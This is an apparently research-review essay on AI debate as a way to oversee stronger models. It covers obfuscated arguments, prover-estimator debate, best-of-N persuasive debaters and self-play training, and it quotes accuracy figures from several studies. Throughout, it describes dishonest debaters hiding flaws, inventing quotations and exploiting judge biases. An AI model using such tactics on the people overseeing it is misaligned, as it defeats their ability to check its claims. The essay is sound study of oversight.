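Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people on physics questions, with human judges. They found several dishonest tricks and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. To prevent this, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which would not know how the argument had developed since.

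They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater gives a long argument with a few bad steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are bad, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A long, correct argument can look the same to the judge, since a dishonest opponent can claim that it too contains an error somewhere. Checking a single step will rarely help the judge tell the two apart, because all the steps in the correct argument are right and so are almost all the steps in the false one.

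Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can establish that a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can deny that RSA-2048 has any prime factors by picking some number X and claiming that there is no factor below X and no factor above it. At least one claim must be false. An opponent who could always tell which one was false could factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. The physics arguments worried them more, because they saw no such giveaway.

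They also gave a recipe in which the debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports their answer, then supports the subclaim in the same way. A debater can follow this recipe without knowing where the errors are, so an opponent with the same knowledge may not know either.

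If such arguments are common, improving both debaters equally could leave judge accuracy unchanged, because the honest side would get better at finding flaws while the dishonest side got better at building arguments whose flaws neither can find. However, Barnes's later view leaves more room for the "too weak" defence. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she wrote that it may be difficult to build obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims. She also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. If so, the human debaters in 2020 may have been weak too.

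Irving added in the same discussion that later experiments on overseeing stronger systems had been too underpowered to detect the problem. A rising trend in short debates about science fiction stories would therefore be weak evidence about whether obfuscation stops the rise on harder questions.

### Changing the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve the problem by changing the protocol. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim where the estimator's probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the new topic, and the process repeats until the judge rules on one small claim.

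The prover earns reward when the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next in the direction the prover predicted, and the available reward grows each round. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to guess where the flaw is and will most likely pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way again, the next error is about one point, so the prover has little to gain. Under the older rules, the honest side would have had to name the false subclaim.

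The researchers prove that an honest prover can guarantee a certain expected reward on nearly all questions if it can solve the subclaims and its argument is stable. They also prove that, against any fixed prover, some estimator can limit the reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Wrong answers therefore lower the reward the prover can guarantee.

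An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof whose ten steps must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can become a 10% doubt about the result. The protocol will tend to reject a true answer if the only arguments for it are too fragile. Barnes pointed out that this rules out arguments in which errors accumulate, and she did not think the protocol solved the original examples of obfuscation.

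The theorem also requires the two sides to have similar abilities. Irving wrote that a prover that is a stronger or very different model could steer arguments in ways the estimator cannot defend against, so strengthening only one side could make things worse. The estimator may also need far more computation than the prover if there are many subclaims, because the bound in the proof grows with 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof builds its estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. Three of the authors found an error in the original definition of stability, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected theorem.

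### A first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY stories. Both started as the same small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in others. The estimator could read the story. Larger commercial models checked the final claims in place of a human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every training iteration, rewarding it for accurate probabilities, and updated the prover once every five iterations so that the estimator could adapt first, in line with the theory.

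Neither side learned much. In the main experiment, the estimator's accuracy on subclaims stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did not show clear learning either. In one sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each of them a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou describe the agents as settling into uninformative strategies or exploiting the estimator's weaknesses. Their measurements suggest a simpler explanation for the prover, which is that training hardly changed it. They say a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

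They also argue that the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale, because the incentives in the theory do not become something that models can learn in training. That may be right, but the experiment cannot establish it. The models were far weaker than GPT-4, the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, and they list model size among their limitations. They did not measure obfuscation, and they say their results do not refute the framework. In the invented figures above, this is the case where the debaters barely improve and nothing changes. The "too weak" defence applies about as well here as it does anywhere, but nobody has yet tested it on this protocol.

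### Can the defence excuse any null result?

If debate fails with one model, a defender can ask for a more capable one. If that model fails too, the defender can say it lacked debate training. If researchers train it and debate still fails, the defender can say they invested too little, and Michael's condition of matching debate's rivals could require a very large budget. The defender can then blame the judge, and after that the protocol.

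Valentine's comment contains a version of this. He imagined people debating before a GPT-4 judge and using strange strategies to fool a language model. He would not be surprised if these broke the link between a debater's persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy, and he would not take that as strong evidence against debate, because language models are much easier to fool in this way than people. He may be right about the judges. But the defence predicts that accuracy will rise as debaters get more persuasive, and on his reasoning, a result where it didn't rise would count against the judge and not against the defence.

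The argument that the debaters were too weak can be tested with the imperfect debaters available now. If weakness was the problem, judge accuracy should rise as debaters improve. Suppose four debaters span 300 Elo points, so that the best wins about 85% of its debates against the worst. Judge accuracies of 66%, 68%, 71% and 73%, from the weakest debater to the strongest, would fit the argument if the baseline did not rise as fast, but a constant 66% would not. A defender could still say that the benefit only starts above some level of skill, but they would need a reason for putting that threshold just beyond the models that researchers have tested.

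The argument that the debaters were too weak only works if researchers measure debater strength separately from judge accuracy. Otherwise it is circular, because the only evidence of weakness is that debate failed. Win rates are a separate measure, but they track how well a debater persuades a particular judge, whereas the argument is about how well it finds and shows flaws. A debater could win more often by appealing to the judge's biases, and if accuracy then stayed flat, that would not show how better flaw-finding would affect it.

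If untrained debaters are too weak for their failures to count against debate, their successes also count for less. GPT-4 was a poor liar in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Judges may do well in a debate because the dishonest side is incompetent, and that advantage could disappear once training makes it better at deceiving them.

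## More persuasive debaters without training

If the early debaters were too weak, judges should choose the right answer more often as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues tested this by varying debaters' strength without training them, using the same kind of hidden-text questions where GPT-4 debaters had failed to beat consultancy. Judge accuracy rose with debater strength. The study won a best-paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, but its appendices contain several results that make it harder to credit the improvement to debater skill alone.

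### Twenty debaters from four models

The researchers built their debaters from four 2023 models, with seven each from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five from GPT-3.5-Turbo and one from Claude 1.3. Debaters built from the same model differed in how much selection and revision went into each argument.

In best-of-N, the debater writes N versions of an argument, up to 32, and uses the one a rating model scores highest. The rating model, which has not read the story, estimates how likely each version is to make a judge choose the debater's answer. Both sides write at the same time, so the rating model reads a placeholder for the opposing argument, in which the opponent just claims to be right. In one story, the narrator, Corrigan, suspects that a man named Gorb is an Earthman posing as an alien to get a job. The debater had to argue that Corrigan does not see Gorb as a hero. The rating model gave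 one version a 99.98% chance of winning and another 95.3%, so the debater used the first.

In critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story writes up to 16 comments on the debater's draft, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument. This made debaters more persuasive, but by less than best-of-N did. The critic sometimes gave advice that a debater arguing for the wrong answer could not follow, and some debaters then conceded. The researchers had to tell debaters that they should not concede and could ignore parts of the critique.

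They used best-of-N instead of training, apart from one small attempt in which they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by winning human debaters from Michael and colleagues' study. They shortened the stories to fit the model's context window. The fine-tuned model ranked between the original GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.0, so they left it out of the main tournament.

### Ratings and accuracy from separate debates

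The researchers ran a chess-style tournament that paired debaters of similar rank. Each of the 20 debaters played four matches, for a total of 40. A match covered 291 questions, each argued from both sides. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, and the researchers computed Elo ratings from the win rates.

They then measured judge accuracy on 400 other questions, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself. Because the two steps used different questions, a debater could not look both persuasive and helpful to the judge just by getting an easy set.

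The two steps are connected through the separate ratings for right and wrong answers. When a model debates its own copy, the Elo formula predicts that

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating for wrong answers − rating for right answers)/400))

A judge accuracy of 76% corresponds to a 200-point gap between the two ratings. If selection raised both ratings by 100 points, the gap and the accuracy would stay the same, which is one way to get a flat trend like Radhakrishnan's.

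Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and that this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. In debates between copies of the same model, judge accuracy correlated strongly with the debaters' ratings.

GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and the rating model, so best-of-N might only have selected arguments that GPT-4-Turbo in particular rates highly. To check this, the researchers had the same transcripts judged by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had played no part in the selection. The table gives the first-named debater's win rate under each judge for some of the matches.

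| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-32 against GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-8 | 81.9% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-16 against GPT-3.5-Turbo with one sample | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1 best-of-4 against Claude 2.1 with one sample | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-16 against GPT-4-Turbo best-of-4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
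| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-16 against GPT-4-Turbo best-of-8 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-16 against GPT-4-Turbo best-of-32 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |

The unseen judges mostly agreed with GPT-4-Turbo about which debaters were better, though their verdicts were closer to even. Judge accuracy also rose with debater rating for all three. But some of the improvement depended on using the same model to rate the arguments and to judge them. When GPT-4-Base chose the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judged them, accuracy fell and was less closely linked to debater skill.

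### Accuracy with the strongest debaters

The researchers compared protocols using GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, one of the strongest debaters, and the same model and selection for the consultants.

| Judge | No help | Single consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

The figures for model judges come from only 47 questions, the same ones that people judged. On the larger set of 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy for every model judge, and it closed 60% of the gap between the judge alone and the judge with the story.

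The ceiling for human judges is less certain because Khan and colleagues did not give their own judges the stories. The 89% figure comes from Pang and colleagues' readers, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so the true ceiling may be higher. Debate recovered 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%.

The researchers trained 30 recruits on easy questions about magazine articles, showing them the correct answers. They then chose 21 as human judges based on how often the recruits agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, without checking whether the verdicts were correct. This keeps the experiment close to the situation it is meant to study, since nobody overseeing a superhuman model would have an answer key for choosing judges.

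In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on the 47 questions. Each judge read finished transcripts for some questions and commented after each round for others. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both formats (p = 0.001 for finished transcripts, p = 0.048 for interactive ones). Commenting made no difference to accuracy in debate, which surprised the researchers because judges who can ask questions can steer the debaters towards whatever is unclear.

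Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. In finished debates, they had at least 75% confidence in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge read a newly generated debate, so the pooling may have cancelled out bad arguments as well as bad judging.

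The unaided human baseline is less closely matched because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. Part of the gap between 60% and 88% could be due to differences in question difficulty.

### Why selecting for persuasion might favour the truth

Best-of-N selects arguments that convince the judge, whether or not their conclusions are true, so it should also help the side with the wrong answer. For consultants, it helped that side more. In debate, it instead widened the right answer's advantage over the wrong one.

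This is likely because the story contains better evidence for the right answer. A debater with the wrong answer can find a few passages that support it, as the one arguing about Teena's isotope lesson did, but the right side usually has a passage that settles the question. Stronger debaters find these passages more often. They used longer quotations, more of which matched the story, and GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Consultants benefit from selection too, but nobody quotes the passages that a dishonest consultant leaves out. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had tried and failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

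Model judges were less accurate when the arguments had no quotations, because debaters could lie more easily. They were much more accurate when they read only the quotations than when they read both. Adding arguments to the quotations mostly helped the debater with the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because they wanted a format that people could read easily.

This matches the 2022 studies, in which human readers did no better with arguments and excerpts than with excerpts alone. It suggests that stronger debaters help in large part by choosing better evidence. In a survey of the human judges, 81% of respondents said they relied mostly on quotations. If better evidence is why accuracy rises, stronger debaters should help most in subjects where a judge can check the evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong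 answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

Model judges discounted invented quotations only after the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions. At first, the judges believed quotations that the checking program had marked as unverified as readily as those it had confirmed. With the new instructions, the judge trusted one side less when the researchers relabelled that side's quotations as unverified.

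Debaters might also argue better for the right answer because it is the one they already favour. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), models earned higher Elo ratings when they defended the position they favoured. The gain was large for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash became much less persuasive when they argued against that position. A debater given one of these stories will usually favour the right answer, so the two explanations are hard to separate in Khan and colleagues' data.

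Whether the advantage comes from the evidence or from the debater's beliefs matters for supervision. Evidence could let a judge catch a debater that sincerely believes something false, but if the judge is mostly detecting what the debater already believes, debate would fail on questions where the debater is confidently wrong. Judge accuracy rose with best-of-N in both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, which is harder to explain by belief, because selecting among a model's arguments does not change what it believes about the story. Training for helpfulness and honesty could also make a model a poor advocate for falsehoods, and the researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

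### Does the trend continue among the strongest debaters?

The best debaters are nearly even in the last two rows of the table of matches. A win rate near 50% in one of these matches has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the tournament cannot distinguish GPT-4-Turbo with 8, 16 or 32 samples. Khan and colleagues report that skill levels off after best-of-16. They suggest that their sampling for best-of-32 may have been too loose and made the arguments too varied.

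The debaters at the top of the graph differ too little in skill to show whether accuracy would keep rising. Most of the range in ratings comes from differences between models, and the choice of model was the best predictor of persuasiveness. But GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo differ in how well they understand a story as well as how well they argue, so the overall trend mixes the effects of both. Comparisons within Claude 2.1 and within GPT-4-Turbo separate these effects better, but they cover a much narrower range of ratings.

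With human judges, the trend depends on only three kinds of debater. In a separate batch of 32 questions, people judged debates by Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). The GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main test was rated 141. These ratings are averages over the model judges. People were less accurate with either of the weaker debaters than in any of the batches with GPT-4 models. Their accuracy was about the same with the two weaker debaters, although the rating gap between those two was more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Ratings from model judges apparently don't track what persuades people very closely. The results fit a steady rise in accuracy, but they also fit a single step between GPT-4-Turbo and everything below it.

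Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate on hidden-text questions, but the advantage of arguing for the correct answer did not grow as clearly with the debaters' ratings.

The researchers' error analysis supports the view that the debaters still had room to improve. They read every debate that a human judge got wrong, often assigning several causes to the same verdict. In 67% of these debates, the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations, usually missing one that would have proved its case or disproved the opponent's. In 26%, it did not answer the opponent properly. In 25%, the judge misread or overlooked something, and in 26%, the right answer was hard to show with quotations.

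Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters, not the human judges, were limiting accuracy. That is plausible, but the people reading the transcripts knew the right answer and had access to the story, which made it easy to see which quotation a debater should have used. A debater that got better at choosing quotations would also choose better ones when arguing for wrong answers.

### GPT-4 beat consultancy before any selection

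Before the main test, the researchers ran seven smaller batches with human judges to develop their method. The first, in November 2023, used GPT-4 with no best-of-N and no critiques, making its debaters the study's closest match to those in Michael and colleagues' null result. Across the batches with GPT-4 models, people who read finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time, and debate beat consultancy in every batch that included both.

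GPT-4 did not fail again without best-of-N selection, so weak debaters were not the whole reason for the null result. In the main test, which used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, people's accuracy was 88%, within the range of the earlier batches. Best-of-N made no obvious difference to people's accuracy with GPT-4 models, though a difference of a few points would be hard to see because each batch used different questions.

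Something else must have changed. Besides the new judges and the fixed number of rounds, the researchers used a stricter set of questions than the usual HARD subset, keeping only those that all the careful readers considered unambiguous. The difference could also be due to chance, since Michael and colleagues had a small sample.

Prompting may also have mattered, and a defender can fairly count better prompts as better debating. In the final version, debaters planned each argument in a private scratchpad and had instructions to attack the opponent's case in the second round and answer criticism in the third. Without such instructions, they often repeated themselves or built up their own case, much as GPT-4 had done in Michael and colleagues' study.

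The first batch also had a flaw that favoured debate. Consultants could not yet write twice as much as each debater, so judges may have had more text to go on in a debate. The researchers corrected this in the sixth batch to rule out that explanation, and debate still won.

### A consultant has little to gain from being right

Khan and colleagues found that persuasion raised accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy. Part of this difference comes from the judge's tendency to agree with a lone consultant.

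A model judge scored 54% after consultancies with GPT-4-Turbo. Accuracy equals ½ + (p − q)/2, where p and q are the rates at which the judge agrees with consultants who have the right and wrong answers, so p was only eight percentage points higher than q. A judge that agrees with consultants 90% of the time can score at most 60%, and one that agrees 95% of the time can score at most 55%. If the strongest consultants won at rates like these, the decline in accuracy followed largely from how often the judge agreed with them.

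A small replication by Fleming, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, shows how this happens. It ran the researchers' published code with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no best-of-N, on 40 questions for each protocol. The judge was right 39 times out of 40 when the consultant defended the right answer and 13 times out of 40 when it defended the wrong one, so it agreed with the consultant in 66 of 80 cases (82.5%). At that rate of agreement, accuracy cannot exceed 67.5%, and it was 65%. (Fleming gives 57.5%, which does not match these counts.) A more persuasive consultant could have won only one more question when it was right, but 13 more when it was wrong.

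Khan and colleagues attribute the same pattern to how developers train chatbots. Models already argue well for true answers, so selection gives them more new ways to argue for false ones. That may be part of it, but a consultant that already wins almost every time it argues for the true answer has little room to improve except when it argues for a false one. This ceiling does not apply to debate, so the rise in debate accuracy is better evidence than the fall in consultancy accuracy.

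Khan and colleagues also did not test double consultancy as a baseline. When Arnesen and colleagues did, the judge was right 75% of the time, against 77% for debate. Khan and colleagues' own test of debate length also suggests that replies add little for model judges. They ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges did best after one or two. After one round, neither side has replied to the other. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse after the second round, and GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds to give each side time to criticise and then defend.

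### The replication and debate

Fleming also reports debate results from the same run, which took about four hours and cost around 60 dollars.

| Protocol | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 16 | 40% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 | 75% |
| Judge with the story | 34 | 85% |

Debate beat the judge alone by far more than chance would explain. It also beat consultancy by 17.5 points, about 2.4 times the standard error of that difference if we treat the verdicts as independent. The replication used the original team's code, questions from the same dataset and one of the same models, so it shows that the result is repeatable but not that it holds in new settings. It tested only one strength of debater, so it cannot test the trend with debater strength. Its 82.5% accuracy is higher than the 76% Khan and colleagues got with best-of-16,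 which shows how much results vary with 40 or 47 questions.

### Only questions with a hidden text

Khan and colleagues wrote in their published conference abstract that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". In the online discussion where Valentine described his team's failed attempts, another researcher objected that this overstated the result. The objector wanted the abstract to make clear that the study covered one reading test, with debaters who knew more than the judge but were not otherwise more capable. Another commenter thought the title was also too broad, since it reads as a general law. Valentine agreed to revise the abstract, and a later version adds the words "On the QuALITY comprehension task" and explains that the judges lack information but are otherwise as capable as the debaters.

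The appendix describes the attempts without a hidden text. The researchers had GPT-4 debate itself before a GPT-4 judge on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Debate did worse than the best way of prompting a single model on every test except TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. When GPT-4 debaters argued before Claude 2, a weaker judge, Claude 2 did no better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than when it answered alone. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, in which case the problem was the judge rather than the debaters.

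They were also more likely to see debaters concede on such tests. It is hard to write a convincing proof of a wrong answer in mathematics, whereas a long story usually contains some passage that can support either side. Reading questions are therefore convenient for studying debate, but it is unclear whether accuracy gains on them would carry over to other subjects.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later tested debate on another kind of question, with GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B judging claims about Covid-19 and climate change. A correct consultant raised accuracy more than a debate did, but a confidently wrong one lowered it sharply. Accuracy was steadier in debate, especially for the weaker judge, though GPT-4o's verdicts still depended on whether the debater with the correct claim spoke first. These results fit the idea that debate protects judges from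 a misleading adviser, but the paper did not test whether accuracy rises as the debaters get stronger.

### Which parts of the defence the study supports

The best-supported premise is that judges do better as debaters become stronger. Khan and colleagues held the judge and the questions fixed, measured debater strength on separate questions, and found that accuracy rose with debater strength for three model judges. A judge answering alone scores the same whoever the debaters are, so debate's lead over that baseline grew too. But the premise requires debate to gain more than its alternatives, and the study did not test a format in which the judge hears both sides without replies, where better quotations could help just as much.

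The claim that weak debaters caused the earlier null result has less support. Like Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that debaters missed important evidence. But debate with GPT-4 beat consultancy in the first batch without best-of-N, so the earlier result may have come from that study's prompts, judges or rounds, or from chance.

The defence also requires the improvement to appear on the kind of task that produced the null result, and it does appear on Michael and colleagues' hidden-text questions. The study does not address the two 2022 experiments, in which people wrote the arguments and readers could open the story. It also does not support the defence on tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see, because the researchers' own attempts at such tasks failed and they did not vary the debaters' strength to find out why.

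## Debaters trained by self-play

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by choosing among arguments that a model could already write. The 2018 proposal was instead to train the model on the debates themselves. Arnesen and colleagues did this in 2024, using the usual hidden-text questions, and found that the judge became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters learned to win. They say this was the first experiment to show such a gain.

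Their debater was a version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with only 8 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of GPT-4 and Claude 2, the debaters in the null results, but both were almost certainly much larger. The result supports the idea that debaters need training, and makes it less plausible that the models of 2023 were too weak to benefit from it.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

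The judge's confidence would serve as the debaters' reward, so it had to be informative. But GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities and sided too readily with a lone consultant. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The model learned to reproduce the human judge's verdict and confidence for each transcript. Because it was trained on human verdicts instead of the correct answers, about a tenth of those verdicts may be wrong.

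They wanted a calibrated judge, meaning one that is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The probability that the fine-tuned judge assigned to each debater's name when choosing the winner was better calibrated than the percentage it wrote down. Before fine-tuning, those probabilities had bunched up near 0 and 1. On held-out transcripts, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original in both debate and consultancy.

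The researchers then kept the judge fixed and never trained it on the Llama debaters' speeches, so any later rise in accuracy has to come from the debaters, unlike the rise in the Claude 2 experiment.

### Copying good speeches, then learning to win

Arnesen and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate better debaters, using 564 speeches by human debaters and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, the strongest set-up in Khan and colleagues' study. They mixed in 1,716 instruction-following examples so that the model would not lose its ability to follow prompts. They trained the consultant the same way on 2,530 consultancy speeches.

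The next stage used a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO). Standard DPO takes two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to write the better one relative to the other. It ignores how much better that response was. Since this judge reports a probability, the researchers changed the method to use the margin. The training minimizes

loss = H(T, M) + α × p(better speech)

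where

T = σ(γ × (r1 − r2))

M = σ(β × [log(p(y1)/p₀(y1)) − log(p(y2)/p₀(y2))])

Here y1 and y2 are two speeches defending the same answer. Their rewards, r1 and r2, are the judge's expected confidence in that answer at the end of the debate. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

T is the target probability that the model prefers the first speech. The researchers set γ to 7 for debate. If the two speeches earn confidences of 80% and 60%, T is about 80%. If they earn 61% and 60%, T is about 52%, so the training barely distinguishes between them. Standard DPO would set T to 100% in both cases.

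M is the preference the model currently shows. It compares p, the probability that the model in training would write a speech, with p₀, the probability that the starting model would have written it. The constant β, here 0.5, controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. H is the cross-entropy, which measures mismatch and is smallest when M equals T. If the model matched the target exactly on the pair scoring 80% and 60%, its odds of writing the first speech rather than the second would be about 16 times what they were at the start. For the pair scoring 61% and 60%, the odds would be only 1.15 times their starting value.

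The last term, with α at 0.005, is meant as a small extra push towards the better speech. As printed, the formula adds this term to a loss, and minimizing that loss would make the better speech less likely. This is the opposite of what the paper describes, so the equation is probably missing a minus sign.

The researchers also tried using the logarithm or the log-odds of the judge's confidence as the reward. After one round of training, both versions beat standard DPO and the model that had only imitated speeches, winning 79% and 76% of the time against the latter. They lost to the version that used the plain confidence, winning 41% and 42% of the time.

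### Turning verdicts into preferences

Arnesen and colleagues branch debates to get pairs of speeches for the same answer. Llama debates a copy of itself, and one side is the target. The target writes two opening speeches and its opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the first round. In each version, the target then writes two versions of its second speech. The judge reads the four finished debates and reports its confidence in the target's answer.

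Suppose, with invented figures, that the two debates following the first opening end at 70% and 50%, and the two following the second end at 60% and 40%. Each opening's score is the average of its two debates, so the first scores 60% and the second 50%. The openings form one pair, and the two second speeches after each opening form another, making three pairs in all. The targets are 67% for the openings and 80% for each pair of second speeches.

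Doing this for both sides of 1,252 questions gave 7,512 pairs. The researchers then generated another 7,512 with the improved model and retrained the imitation model on both sets.

Every training pair compares two speeches for the same answer, so the training contains no information about which answer is right. The debater with the wrong answer gets as much training as its opponent. If accuracy still rises, the skills they learn must help the debater with the right answer more.

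### Four points for the judge

The researchers tested the models on 433 questions from the HARD subset, leaving out questions whose stories appeared in the training transcripts. The model that had only imitated speeches won 31% of its debates against models from other stages of training. The final model won 67%, and it beat the imitation model 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy was four points higher with the final model than with the imitation model.

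A four-point rise on 433 questions means about 17 more correct verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶, but 17 extra correct verdicts could not produce a p-value that low even if no verdict had changed for the worse. The test must therefore use repeated debates or intermediate stages of training, and it overstates the certainty if it treats several debates on one question as independent. The rise is still probably real, because it appears separately on easier and harder questions and again in a second experiment with shorter debates.

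It is small compared with the debaters' improvement, though. The trained model beats its former self in more than four out of five debates, so it has learned a lot about persuading this judge, but most of what it learned works about as well for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Consultancy training produced no trend in accuracy. Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which made a decline in accuracy almost certain. The retrained judge was far more sceptical. It agreed with the first Llama consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about half the time (the paper gives both 50% and 52%), so accuracy could have risen or fallen.

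If accuracy stayed at 68%, the average for this format, the judge went from accepting about 54% of true claims and 18% of false ones to about 68% and 32%. The consultant became more convincing by the same amount whether or not it was right. This is better evidence against training on a lone advocate than the decline that Khan and colleagues found.

### Where debate's lead comes from

Debate was nine points more accurate than single consultancy, averaged over the stages of training. The two intermediate baselines show how much of that lead depends on having an opponent. The last two columns split the questions by whether the imitation model, when given a choice, defended the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time.

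| Protocol | All questions | Debater preferred the right answer | Debater preferred the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Averaging the verdicts from two separate consultancies adds four points, partly because it cancels the judge's bias and partly because one answer sometimes has a much stronger case. Putting the two cases side by side adds three more, because the judge can compare them directly. So seven of the nine points come from hearing both sides, and only the last two require an opponent.

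These averages include the early stages, before training had done much, so the lead over double consultancy was probably larger by the end. Debate also led single consultancy by nine points, both on questions where the debater preferred the right answer and on those where it preferred the wrong one, but opposition accounted for only 0.3 of those points in the first group and 3.7 in the second. The second group contains only about 150 questions, so the difference may not hold up, but it is in the direction a supporter of debate would hope for.

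The split also bears on a worry about Khan and colleagues' results, that a judge might simply detect which answer the debaters believe. If that were happening here, the judge's accuracy would fall below 50% on the questions where the model preferred the wrong answer, but it was 65.7%. However, the model picks correctly only two times in three, so its preference may not amount to much of a belief, and the researchers had trained it to defend answers rather than find them.

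The paper compares debate only with forms of consultancy. It gives no figures for the judge working alone or for the judge with the story, so readers cannot tell how much of the performance gap debate recovered.

### Replies added almost nothing

Having an opponent could help because debaters can answer each other and because training rewards them for speeches that hold up next to a rival's. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for debates with only one speech per side, in which neither debater could reply to the other. Judges were as accurate after one speech per side as after two.

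In this shorter format, debate and double consultancy both give the judge two independently written speeches, and only the models' training differs. The debater was trained to convince a judge who had also read a case for the other answer, while the consultant was trained to convince a judge who had read only its own case. Judges were equally accurate with the two kinds of model at the start. In the second half of training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant. The last two points therefore seem to come from training against an opponent, and little or none of that gain from the replies.

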